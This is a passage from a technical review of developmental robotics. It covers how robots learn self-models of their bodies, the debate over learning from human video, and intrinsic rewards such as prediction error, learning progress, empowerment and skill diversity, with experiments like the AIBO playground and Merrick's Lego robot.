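
The learning procedure that people write could be specific to a body, and so could the model or controller it produces. A general procedure might still produce a model for each robot that fits no other robot.

### Working out unknown sensors and motors

*Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce and Kuipers, 1997) describes a learning program that controlled a simulated robot without being told what the robot's sensors measured or what its motors did. The program received 29 numbers and could send two. Of the 29 inputs, 24 came from a ring of distance sensors (one of them broken), one from a battery meter and four from a compass. The two outputs drove the robot's left and right treads.

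The program first sent random motor commands, each for one second, for five minutes. It then compared every pair of sensors in two ways. One measure was the average difference between their readings,

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} |x_i(\tau) - x_j(\tau)|$$

and the other compared how often each sensor gave high, middling or low values. Two sensors counted as similar if, on both measures, the distance between them was less than twice the distance from either one to its own nearest neighbour. The program then linked similar sensors into chains, so that sensors on opposite sides of the ring could end up in the same group even though their readings had little in common. All 23 working distance sensors formed one group, and the other six sensors each stayed on their own.

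Next, the program worked out how the grouped sensors were arranged. It gave each one a position $p_i$ and moved the positions around to reduce the error

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{ij}\left(\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert - d_{ij}\right)^2$$

Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation, and the resulting layout was a ring with a gap at the broken sensor. When Pierce and Kuipers replaced the ring of sensors with a small simulated camera looking down on a photograph, the same steps recovered the camera's five-by-five grid of light sensors.

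To study the motors, the program tried 32 combinations of the two motor signals, many times each in different places, and measured how the pattern of readings moved across the layout. It used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce these movements to a few basic effects, then looked for a command that produced each one. The result was one control for turning and another for advancing, although the actual motors drove a left and a right tread.

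The program had no description of this body, but its methods assume a lot about bodies in general. Neighbouring sensors must give similar readings, but Pierce and Kuipers say real sonar may not, because sound can bounce away from a surface at an angle. The motors must have roughly linear effects, the robot must stop immediately when the signals go to zero, and nothing else in the world may move. The simulation also had no sensor noise. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later said in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* (2001) that the work had solved "a very restricted version" of the problem.

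The program also had a human model of what to learn. It organised its knowledge in a hierarchy from raw sensations to a map of places and paths. Kuipers (1996) traces the theory behind this hierarchy to observations of human spatial reasoning and child development. In the earlier *Map-Learning Critter*, Kuipers (1985) had set out to emulate how people learn a spatial environment. Designers can therefore remove assumptions about a robot's body and still keep human concepts.

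### Recovering from a broken leg

A robot may have to learn its body again after an accident. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two tilt sensors. Its program searched for a self-model, here a simulated body that would tilt as the real one did:

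1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program creates 15 candidate self-models and adjusts them to fit all the recordings so far.
3. It searches for the movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program adjusts the models again.

After 16 movements, the program used the most accurate model to develop a way of walking in simulation, and the physical robot then carried it out.

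Bongard and colleagues compared this method with two others that used random movements throughout. One collected all 16 recordings before modelling, and the other alternated between moving and modelling. All three used about the same amount of computation. Each was run 30 times before the lower part of one leg broke off and 30 times after.

| | Random, modelling at the end | Random, modelling throughout | Movements chosen by disagreement |
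|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The difference in the number of correct body plans, 13 against 7, could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.17). The measurement errors are much stronger evidence that choosing informative movements helps.

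A robot on its own can't check its model of its body against the truth. Bongard and colleagues found that the final models tended to be more accurate when they agreed with one another, so they picked the run with the most agreement and used its best model for walking. The robot moved forward fairly consistently with gaits developed on this model, but not with random movements. After the damage, starting from the same model, it found a new gait that kept it moving forward.

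This selection makes the method seem to need fewer movements than it did. Thirty runs of 16 movements come to 480, and Bongard and colleagues criticise trial-and-error methods for needing hundreds or thousands of physical tests. A single run would usually have produced the wrong body plan.

They also told the program that the body consisted of eight limbs arranged in a plane. After the damage, they kept the arrangement fixed and let only the limbs' sizes change, which suits a shortened leg but not an added one. They chose explicit simulations over neural networks partly because a person can check a simulated body by looking at it. The form of the robot's self-model thus partly reflects what people find easy to inspect.

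### One self-model for several tasks

Lipson and his doctoral student Robert Kwiatkowski took up self-modelling again in *Task-Agnostic Self-Modeling Machines* (2019), using a robot with four degrees of freedom (four independent ways to move). According to Slashdot's *Engineers Create a Robot That Can 'Imagine' Itself*, the robot started with no information about whether it was shaped like a spider, a snake or an arm. It made random movements, which the researchers called babbling, and after about a day of intensive computing it had a simulation of itself. It could use this simulation to perform new tasks and to detect and compensate for damage.

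"Task-agnostic" means that the data come from movements not aimed at any task. Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019), in *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots*, tested the practical benefit by training controllers inside a learned self-model and then transferring them to the environment it modelled. They report that learning the self-model took far less data than learning even one task directly, and that new tasks then required no further data. That environment was itself a simulation, so the tests did not include the friction and wear of a physical robot.

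This comes closer to a practical argument for learning before anyone sets a task than anything in the 2005 experiments does. But it applies only to knowledge of the body, and people still chose the tasks the controllers learned.

Designers also decide which facts about the body a self-model should predict. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fully body visual self-modeling of robot morphologies* that earlier self-models predicted only limited aspects of the body, such as the position of the end effector (the gripper or tool at the tip of an arm). Such a model helps with reaching, but it may not show that the elbow is about to hit a shelf. A designer who thinks of an arm as something that carries a hand would naturally choose to model the hand's position and ignore the elbow's.

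### Inferring the body from video

A soft robot's body plan is hard to write down because the robot bends everywhere instead of at a few joints. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* by using a method called neural Jacobian fields. Their work appeared in *Nature* on 25 June 2025, according to MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself*.

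For each visible point on the robot, a neural network estimates how far the point will move, and in which direction, if a motor command changes slightly:

$$\delta \mathbf{x} = J(\mathbf{x}, I)\,\delta \mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the point, $I$ is a camera image, $\delta \mathbf{u}$ is the change in the commands and $\delta \mathbf{x}$ is the resulting movement. The matrix $J$ has one column for each command. If changing the third command doesn't move the thumb, the third column is zero at every point on the thumb.

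To train the network, Li and colleagues placed 12 depth cameras around a robot and recorded it carrying out random commands for two to three hours. The network received an image from one camera and the change in commands, and predicted the motion that another camera would record. It learned from the difference between its prediction and the actual video, so nobody had to label body parts. After training, the controller needed only one camera. About 12 times a second, it searched for commands that would move points on the robot in the desired way.

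They used the same procedure on four very different machines:

- a 3D-printed, air-driven hand that cost about $300 to make;
- a soft platform that moves like a wrist;
- a rigid four-fingered Allegro hand with 16 motors, which costs over $15,000;
- a hobbyist's arm that cost $270 and has a lot of play in its joints.

The Allegro hand opened and closed its fingers with errors of less than 3 degrees per joint and 4 millimetres at each fingertip. The cheap arm traced shapes absent from its training data with an average error below 6 millimetres. When Li and colleagues glued a rod carrying 350 grams of weights to the soft platform, the platform still came within about 7 millimetres of its target without retraining.

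The learning procedure needed no modification for each body, which supports Blank and colleagues, but every robot needed its own recordings, so the results support Weng and colleagues on what the procedure produces. All four robots are manipulators, so the results don't cover the full range of robots that Blank and colleagues had in mind. Li and colleagues explain that an external camera may not show whether a walking robot's foot is touching the ground, which influences the effect of moving the leg.

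The method assumes that everything relevant to how the body moves is visible to a camera. Li and colleagues also set a safe range for each command by hand and let the robot settle after each command. Although the robots learned how their own bodies move, people still demonstrated the tasks. They operated the robots by remote control and filmed them, and the controller then reproduced the motion of points in the film.

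Other researchers have relaxed some of these requirements. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a 2026 survey, describes a legged robot with 12 joints that learned to predict its own movements from a single camera mounted on its body. The survey reports that the robot's learned model needed no prior description of the body and could reveal damage when its predictions stopped matching the camera images.

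In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blurred or noisy images made existing vision-based methods worse at estimating a robot's shape, at planning, and at recovering from damage. They restored nearly normal performance by cleaning up the images and separating the robot from cluttered backgrounds.

*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method for identifying damage to a robot's body without cameras. The damaged robot walks with its usual gait while a motion sensor records its movement, and a program compares the recording with simulations of probable kinds of damage. The method avoids random exploratory movements because they could cause further damage. But the designer has to supply both the physics model and the list of damage to simulate.

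Built-in assumptions about the body can save data. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), self-modelling needs many samples but can handle very large changes in how a robot moves, while adjusting the controller directly often works only if the damaged robot still behaves much like the simulation of the intact one. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026) describes the body by its screw axes, the lines its parts turn around and slide along. This is a compact description of a machine with rigid parts, but a poor one of the soft hand that Li and colleagues used.

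### One controller for many bodies

Another way to cope with different bodies is to train one controller on several of them. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* reports a controller for getting up after a fall, trained on seven humanoid robots. It succeeded up to 86% of the time on robots it had not been trained on, without further training.

That result is impressive because getting up depends heavily on the lengths and weights of the limbs. However, "up to" means 86% was the best figure, and all the robots were humanoids. Robots with two arms, two legs and a torso need similar movements to get up. A wheeled robot might be unable to get up at all, and a controller that had learned what humanoid bodies have in common would be of little use to it.

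The large commercial models also cover families of bodies. LingBot-VLA learned from robots that all had two arms. π0.7 learned from many kinds of robots, but its prompt includes some information about how each one is controlled.

Both kinds of training depend on people deciding which bodies belong together. Pierce and Kuipers' program had to discover that its motors could turn and advance the robot. A controller trained on seven humanoids does not have to discover this, because its designers have already arranged the sensors and commands so that it can use them on all seven. This is probably a sensible compromise for most purposes, but it leaves open whether one architecture could learn to use an arm, wheels and legs, as Blank and colleagues hoped.

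### Human bodies as a source of data

Blank and colleagues regarded assumptions about human bodies as a pitfall. Humanoid companies build robots that fit those assumptions, partly so that the robots can learn from people. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks quotes Figure as arguing that humanoids can learn directly from everyday human video because "their perspectives and kinematics mirror our own". He also quotes a press report that Tesla had moved away from motion-capture suits and remote operation, and that its workers instead wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick up objects.

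Remote operation is the more established method. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who describes operators recording the same 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times and training a network to imitate it. Holson estimates from videos that this method is accurate to within one to three centimetres. It can handle towels and T-shirts, which need little more than pinching, pulling and letting go. But the operator has limited control of the robot's fingers and can feel almost nothing the robot touches.

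Figure and Tesla announced training methods without reporting experiments, so their statements don't show how much a robot learns from the video. The overall performance of π0.7 doesn't show this either, because its training mixes human video with data from robots. A fair test would train two copies of a humanoid, one with human video and one without, on some tasks that depend on force and some that don't. Repeating the test on a robot with a different shape would show whether the video helps because the humanoid looks like a person.

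### Brooks's objection and the best reply

Brooks argues that human video leaves out the information that matters most for dexterity. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

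Brooks also argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded because engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for instance, split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone research on what human listeners need to hear. No comparable technology exists for recording and replaying touch. He suspects that dexterity involves plans adjusted by touch along the way, and that a direct mapping from current sensor readings to the next action may be the wrong thing to learn.

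The historical argument is only an analogy. Speech and writing are made for human ears and eyes, so it isn't surprising that human-like processing suits them. To pick up a match, a robot needs information about physical contact, but not necessarily from anything resembling human skin. Brooks also has a commercial interest in the dispute, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots, although he has sold humanoids too.

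The best reply to Brooks came from a reader of his essay, who argued that the woman with numb fingertips had learned to light matches before she lost her sense of touch. Her difficulty doesn't show that a system trained without touch would fail, because it might learn to rely on other signals from the start. Brooks answered that he didn't object to other kinds of sensor. His claim was that ordinary colour cameras alone will not be enough.

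Li and colleagues mention that people operating a robot with a video-game controller can learn within minutes to pick up and place objects by sight alone, which supports the reader's side. But these people have spent their lives handling things, and picking and placing is one of the easier jobs. Another reader pointed out that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that someone without touch couldn't pick out an object in a bag by feel.

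His bag example shows the real limit. A robot with cameras can sometimes act to reveal a difference it can't detect at first, as Nolfi's robot did with walls and cylinders. For example, it can squeeze a tomato and watch it deform. But if a loose grip and a firm one look the same from every angle until the object falls, more video will not help the robot choose between them in time. Neither Brooks nor his readers say how many useful tasks are like this, which is an empirical question.

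### When resemblance helps

Human video shows where hands and objects go, but not the forces that move them. In the terms Nolfi borrowed, it is closer to a distal description than a proximal one. A humanoid robot can use more of this record because its arms can follow a similar path and it sees the scene from a similar height. Human examples are likely to fit well when the task mostly requires following the right path, as in folding a towel. But if success depends on detecting a slip at the fingertips, a robot with human-shaped fingers and no sense of touch may copy every visible movement and still drop what it is holding.

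A humanoid's resemblance to people can also be misleading when it walks. People store energy in their tendons and reuse it at the next step, whereas Brooks describes current humanoids as stiff machines that balance using powerful motors. He calculates that doubling a robot's size multiplies the energy involved by eight, and advises staying three metres away from a full-sized humanoid when it is walking. A reader involved with Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, replied that motors can now imitate springs. Even so, a person who judges a robot by its shape may expect it to fall like a human, when its legs could swing with dangerous force.

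Many human concepts don't require a human-like body. A suction cup can pick up a parcel without fingers, and Brooks notes that packaging and suction grippers have developed together, so suction is now the easiest way to lift soft parcels. The robot's resemblance to a human body matters much more when people supply the movements as well as the task.

Some researchers therefore record human skill through the robot's own hand. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand rigidly attached about ten centimetres away. The person's fingers drive the robot's fingers and feel some of the force on their joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact. The person still chooses the task and how to perform it, but the recordings come from the hand that will later do the work.

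## How behaviour is grown from an intrinsic learning process

When a person controls a robot hand with a glove, the person decides which movements are worth making. A developmental robot has no one to guide it this way, so its designer needs another way to determine which movements it repeats, which it drops, and when it tries something new. Most designers use an intrinsic reward, which is based on the robot's own experience.

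### What makes a reward intrinsic

Barto and Şimşek explain in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* that intrinsic and extrinsic reward can't be distinguished by whether they come from inside or outside the robot, because in one sense all reward comes from inside. Textbooks on reinforcement learning put the source of reward, the "critic", in the learner's environment, but an animal's critic is in its head. A pat on the back is rewarding only because the brain turns the touch into a reward signal.

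Barto and Şimşek define the two kinds by their purpose instead. Extrinsic reward comes from a problem-specific function, such as one that gives a program a point for winning at backgammon. Intrinsic reward comes from a function designed to help with learning a wide class of problems. In symbols, with $k$ for the task and $\phi_t$ for whatever the robot has learned so far,

$$r^{\text{ext}}_t = R_k(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1}), \qquad r^{\text{int}}_t = R(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1}, \phi_t)$$

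A new task needs a new $R_k$, while $R$ stays the same. This makes the distinction between them a matter of degree. A reward for causing loud noises might be useful in many rooms, but where the task is to ring a bell, it is close to a hint.

Designers can add intrinsic and extrinsic rewards together, but Barto and Şimşek warn that this effectively changes the problem. The robot may pursue the intrinsic reward and neglect its task. They suggest making the intrinsic reward fade over time, or giving the robot a developmental phase with only intrinsic rewards, followed by a mature phase with only extrinsic ones. They consider a strict separation of the phases unrealistic and unnecessary, but useful for studying intrinsic rewards.

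Much of the inspiration comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who proposed that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity encourage exploration, and that moderate novelty is the most rewarding. These terms don't specify a computation. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan complained that developmental roboticists had implemented them ad hoc, and proposed a definition based on Berlyne's theory.

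### The learning loop

The commonest designs add a predictor $f_\phi$ to the controller $\pi_\theta$. The robot then repeats these steps:

1. The controller chooses a command $a_t$, and the predictor estimates the next sensor readings, $\hat{x}_{t+1} = f_\phi(x_t, a_t)$.
2. The robot carries out the command and records the actual readings, $x_{t+1}$.
3. The program measures the prediction error, $e_t = \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1} \rVert^2$.
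4. It computes a reward $r_t$ from this error, or from a record of past errors.
5. It adjusts $\phi$ to improve the predictions and $\theta$ to obtain more reward.
6. The controller chooses the next command.

Because the predictor keeps improving, an action can earn less reward the more often the robot repeats it. An extrinsic reward for stacking cups is the same for the thousandth cup as for the first. With a suitable intrinsic reward, stacking earns less reward once the predictor has learned how cups behave, and the robot moves on without anyone telling it to. Whether it moves on to something worthwhile depends on the formula in step 4.

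### Prediction error and the television problem

The simplest formula uses the error itself as the reward:

$$r_t = e_t$$

The robot seeks out whatever it predicts worst. This is a sensible way to learn if everything in its surroundings is predictable in principle, because its largest errors then occur where it has most to learn. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, say that the method works well in such surroundings, provided that any noise is equally strong everywhere. They say several early curiosity systems use this method, including work by Weng's group and by Marshall, who co-wrote the 2005 argument against preset tasks.

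The method fails when the robot finds something it can never predict. Suppose a robot can look at a bare wall, watch random noise on a television, or push a ball. Its prediction error stays at 0.02 for the wall and 0.90 for the television, but for the ball it falls from 0.60 to 0.40 with practice.

| Activity | Error at first | Error after practice | Reward from raw error | Reward from the fall in error |
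|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching television noise | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pushing the ball | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60, falling to 0.40 | 0.20 |

A robot that maximises raw error chooses to watch the television. Watching doesn't reduce the error, so the robot has no reason to stop, and it gives up the ball, the only thing it could learn from.

Oudeyer and colleagues describe a case of the problem without a television, in which a robot repeatedly runs into a wall at speed because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take precise knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so to the robot it may as well be noise. The collisions can also damage the robot.

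### Learning progress

The last column of the table shows the usual remedy, which rewards a fall in the error rather than the error itself:

$$r_t = \bar{e}_{t-\tau} - \bar{e}_t$$

Here $\bar{e}_t$ is the average of the most recent errors and $\bar{e}_{t-\tau}$ is the same average a little earlier. The wall and the television both give a reward of zero. The ball gives a reward of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the robot pushes the ball until its predictions stop improving.

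This formula also goes wrong if the program averages errors over whatever the robot has just been doing. When the robot turns from the television to the wall, its error drops from 0.90 to 0.02. The program counts this as progress of 0.88, more than four times the progress from the ball, although the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that such a robot will keep switching between activities instead of practising any of them.

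Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity therefore compares errors only within one kind of situation, and works out the kinds as it goes. It starts with a single region containing every combination of sensor readings and motor commands. When a region has collected a set number of examples (250 in the paper's illustration of how much computation the method needs), the program splits it in two. It tries cutting along each sensor or motor variable and keeps the cut that makes the outcomes within each part most alike. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. The program computes progress in a region by comparing averages of about 25 of these errors, taken 15 examples apart.

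To choose an action, the program samples candidate actions, finds the region each one falls in, and picks the one whose region has recently shown the most progress. It looks only one step ahead. It also takes a random action, typically 35% of the time, because otherwise it might never return to a region that had shown no progress on early visits.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot with a toy that reacted to sound. At each step the robot set its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, then tried to predict its distance from the toy. Low pitches made the toy move at random, so the robot could not learn to predict the distance. Middle pitches made the toy stand still, so the robot could learn how its own movement changed the distance. High pitches made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero.

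The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on high pitches, where prediction was easy. When it had nothing more to learn there, it moved on to middle pitches, and it rarely chose low ones. Across 100 runs, it learned to predict the middle-pitch situations about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. In a typical run, its error levelled off after about 5,000 actions, compared with 11,000 for random action. A robot that sought the largest errors also did worse, because it spent its time on sounds from which it could learn nothing.

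For about the first 3,000 actions the random robot was ahead, because a third of its actions used middle pitches while the curious robot was still practising the easy ones. The curious robot started with those because they gave the fastest early progress, though they weren't necessarily the most useful to learn.

A student project, *Curiously Adaptive Growing Intelligent Neural Gas*, tried something close to the television example on a physical robot, Sony's AIBO dog. The robot sat in front of a monitor showing three moving circles. It attended to the circles whose paths it could predict and ignored movement it could not learn. However, the students report that real sensor data still caused some of the problems that earlier systems had.

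Learning progress is harder to measure than raw error because the program has to detect a small trend in noisy numbers, which takes many examples from each region. Fifteen examples may be too few to show a slow improvement. The formula also gives the same value to learning to grip a cup and learning how a curtain moves if the error falls equally fast for both.

### Empowerment and diversity of skills

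Two other signals reward a robot for its influence on what happens rather than for how well it predicts. Both use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one of them, called empowerment, in 2005. It is the channel capacity from a robot's actions to its later sensor readings:

$$\mathcal{E}(x_t) = \max_{p(a_{t:t+n-1})} I(A_{t:t+n-1};\, X_{t+n} \mid x_t)$$

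Empowerment measures how much a robot's choice among all possible sequences of $n$ actions from its current situation can determine what it senses afterwards. The formula takes the maximum of this measure over all probability distributions on the sequences. A robot that maximises empowerment moves to situations where its actions can most affect what it senses.

When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Suppose a robot can move one square north, south, east or west. On an open floor, the four moves lead to four places it can tell apart, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a dead end, three moves leave it where it was and one takes it out, so it has two distinguishable outcomes and its empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. It should therefore prefer the open floor.

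Television noise doesn't attract this robot, because the picture is equally random whatever the robot does. But empowerment counts outcomes without regard to their value. Four positions of a disconnected switch add as many bits as four useful tools, as long as the sensors can distinguish them. A robot that has reached the situation with the most options also has no reason to leave it or to use any of them. The calculation grows quickly too, since four actions give more than a million possible sequences over ten steps.

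The other signal rewards a robot for developing skills that differ from one another. The program gives the controller a number $z$, chosen at random, as an extra input, and each value of $z$ stands for one skill. A second network, $q$, looks at the resulting situation and estimates which skill the robot was using. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between skill and state, and the usual reward is

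$$I(Z;X) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X), \qquad r_t = \log q(z \mid x_t) - \log p(z)$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the skill before observing $X$, and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The robot earns a high reward when a second network can easily recognise the skill, so the skills become more distinct. Eysenbach and colleagues popularised this approach in 2018 with a method called *Diversity Is All You Need*.

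The behaviours need not become interesting. An arm could hold still at 16 slightly different angles, and if the second network can tell the angles apart, the robot earns the full 4 bits, as much as it could earn for 16 ways of handling objects. Designers often respond by restricting the second network's input, for example to the robot's position on the floor, but then they have decided which differences count.

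### An AIBO on a play mat

The best-known physical test of learning progress is the playground experiment by Oudeyer and colleagues. They put an AIBO on a baby's play mat with one toy that it could bite and another that it could bash with its leg. It couldn't walk, and it had three ready-made movements:

- turning its head, with settings for left-right and up-down;
- bashing, with settings for strength and angle;
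- crouching to bite in the direction of its gaze, with a setting for depth.

After each action, which took about a second, three sensors gave yes-or-no readings of whether the robot saw an object, had something in its mouth, or detected something swinging in front of it. Visual tags on the toys made them easy to recognise. The program had no built-in information linking the sensors to the movements. Bashing the toy, for example, set off the swing sensor only if the robot was also looking at the toy, because the sensor was in its head.

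The toys came to rest before each new action, so the robot never had to learn the effects of a long sequence of actions. Even so, one experiment took nearly a day.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the behaviours appeared in this order:

1. The robot acted at random and hardly ever bit or bashed anything successfully.
2. It stopped biting and bashing, and only moved its head.
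3. It bit in all directions, without aiming at the toy it could bite.
4. It bashed in the same aimless way.
5. It looked back and forth around one object.
6. It bit the right toy, often successfully, and later returned to this.
7. It bashed the right toy while looking at it.

No one programmed this order, but it follows the number of settings the robot had to explore for each behaviour, which Oudeyer and colleagues count as two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing.

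The researchers repeated the experiment several times with the physical robot and saw similar patterns, but needed more runs to measure them. They therefore recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, fitted a model that predicted the sensor readings, and ran the learning program 200 times on this model. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and of successful bashing in 78%. The complete pattern was a period of looking, followed by aimless biting before accurate biting and aimless bashing before accurate bashing. It appeared in 68 runs (34%). Most runs fitted the pattern when looking first was not required. In one of the exceptions, the robot focused on accurate bashing before anything else.

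The 200 runs are good evidence that the program produces an orderly sequence more often than not, but weaker evidence of why. Oudeyer and colleagues are surely right that random action would have produced flat curves instead of periods of concentration, but they compared learning progress with raw error only on the simulated wheeled robot. That comparison would have been interesting on the play mat, where people walking past could set off the swing sensor unpredictably.

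Oudeyer and colleagues argue that scoring a developmental robot on preset tasks risks "anthropomorphic bias", because people tend to test robots on tasks that people can learn. They recommend tracking the robot's own predictions and the complexity of its behaviour instead. Yet their main results count successful bites and bashes, which are distal descriptions. These were natural to count because the designers had built in both movements and a sensor to detect when each succeeded.

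Other versions included communication. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) placed a robot driven by learning progress among objects, only some of which communicated, to explore whether children might discover communication through play. *What do we learn about development from baby robots?* (Oudeyer, 2017) describes a playground robot that finally explored vocal exchanges with another robot. Oudeyer reports that repeated runs often followed the same sequence of phases but sometimes reversed their order. He attributes the differences to small physical accidents, which continued learning amplifies.

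### Four value systems on a Lego robot

Few researchers had compared different intrinsic rewards on the same machine. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, did so with a crab-like robot made from a Lego Mindstorms kit. One motor moved its left legs and another its right. The robot sensed its motors' position and movement, and its own tilt and acceleration.

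Merrick used the same learning method throughout and changed only the reward:

- *Novelty* was high for unfamiliar situations. It fell each time the robot met a situation and recovered while the situation was absent.
- *Interest* was highest for moderately novel situations, as Berlyne had suggested.
- *Competence* rewarded the robot for repeating a situation while its estimates were still improving, until the remaining error was small.
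- The *random* system issued a random number between −1 and 1.

Each system ran five times for 4,000 steps, or about half an hour. Merrick looked for cycles, or repeated sequences of postures, and defined stability as the share of time the robot spent in them. All three motivated systems were significantly more stable than the random one, with no significant difference among them, but all three still spent more than half their time outside any cycle.

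Robots seeking novelty or interest returned to the same behaviour up to three times, in short bursts, while those seeking competence practised each behaviour once, for longer. The most common cycles were three postures long for novelty and two for interest and competence. With random rewards, the most common cycle was a single posture, meaning the robot was holding still.

The robots mostly learned to raise and lower their legs. Some of their cycles were up to 106 postures long but had no obvious function. None of the robots learned to walk with two motors and these general rewards. An earlier, simpler robot of Merrick's had learned a ten-posture walking cycle, but a single motor drove all its legs, and its reward specifically encouraged cycles.

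Stability is also a poor measure on its own. When Merrick removed the penalty for very familiar situations from the interest reward, the robot scored very high for stability without ever moving. Its starting posture still earned slightly more than zero, and everything it hadn't tried had an initial value of zero, so it kept repeating that posture.

In Merrick's experiments, novelty-seeking robots did at least as well as interest-seeking ones despite noisy sensors, although researchers had generally expected noise to trouble them more. She attributes this to random readings recurring too rarely for the robot to learn to seek them. The television problem remains, because raw novelty is dangerous when some action reliably produces noise. A robot can't choose to get a noisy accelerometer reading, but it can look at a television at any time and receive fresh noise.

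### Behaviour without a reward

All these designs compute a score and train or select actions to raise it. In *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence* (2015), Der and Martius argue that a rule that changes the connections in a robot's controller can lead it to develop purposeful-looking behaviour without any reward, curiosity or motivation system.

The controller has a single layer. Each motor command depends on a weighted sum of the sensor readings:

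$$a_i = \tanh\left(\sum_j C_{ij}\, x_j + h_i\right)$$

Hebb's rule, a familiar way to change the weights, strengthens a connection when both of its ends are active. In a variant, $C_{ij}$ grows in proportion to $\dot{a}_i \dot{x}_j$, where a dot denotes a rate of change. Under either rule, the weights don't grow if the motors are still, because the product is then zero.

Der and Martius replace the motor's own signal with one inferred from the outside world. Their rule is

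$$\tau\, \dot{C}_{ij} = \left(\sum_k M_{ik}\, \dot{x}'_k\right) \dot{x}_j - C_{ij}$$

Here $x'$ is the set of sensor readings a moment after $x$. The matrix $M$ is a simple inverse model, which translates a change in the sensors into the motor change that would normally cause it. The term $-C_{ij}$ makes old connections fade, and $\tau$ sets how quickly. The program also rescales the weights to keep the feedback between sensors and motors strong enough to sustain movement.

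The rule links what changes now to what changes next, even if the robot didn't cause the change. Der and Martius's *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots* demonstrates this on a physical arm with nine artificial muscles. All the weights begin at zero, so the motors don't move. Gravity or a nudge stretches the tendons, which changes the sensor readings and produces the first non-zero weights, and the arm begins to move slightly.

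When a half-full bottle is attached to the arm, the water soon hits the bottle's sides, and the impact travels through the springs in the muscles to the sensors. Movements that match the rhythm of the water strengthen the connections that produce them, and the arm ends up shaking the bottle.

When Der and Martius attached the arm to the crank of a wheel, the same program, updating 100 times a second, turned the wheel. With a brush attached, the arm wiped a table after a person had guided it. Such arms are hard to control by conventional means because tightening one muscle affects all the others and the shoulder dislocates if the tendons go slack. Der and Martius report that the shoulder never dislocated in their experiments.

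These demonstrations are impressive, but Der and Martius don't count how often each behaviour appeared or compare the rule with another method on the same arm. People also helped at important moments. In one demonstration an experimenter pushed the wheel to start it, and the table and the guiding hand together forced the arm into a wiping motion.

The 2015 experiments with simulated robots show a similar division of labour. A humanoid with 18 motors fell face down and, after a series of other movements, began to crawl forward. Der and Martius note that if each motor had only five possible commands, the robot would have almost four trillion combinations at every step, so it could hardly have found crawling by trying them all. They attribute the forward direction to the shape of the body, since the lower legs get in the way of crawling backwards.

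A six-legged robot, whose body is nearly the same front to back, mostly swayed or jumped on the spot. To make it walk, Der and Martius gave it delayed copies of some sensor readings and set $M$ by hand, specifying which joints should move in step or in opposition. The robot then produced several gaits, the first within seconds, and some of the changes between them were spontaneous. They hadn't chosen a particular gait, but they had built in a good deal of information about what walking involves.

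The claim that no motive is needed is partly about words. Der and Martius acknowledge that, with some approximations, their rule also follows from reducing the quantity

$$\lVert M\dot{x}' - \dot{a} \rVert^2$$

This is the mismatch between the motor changes the robot made and the changes inferred from its later sensor readings. They say readers may call this an intrinsic motivation if they like. It differs from learning progress in that the program never estimates the value of an activity or chooses between activities on that basis. The program needs no record of past errors, so it can respond at once to the movement of the water. Without that record, however, it can't determine that the robot can still learn from the ball but not from the wall.

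### Whether skills build on one another

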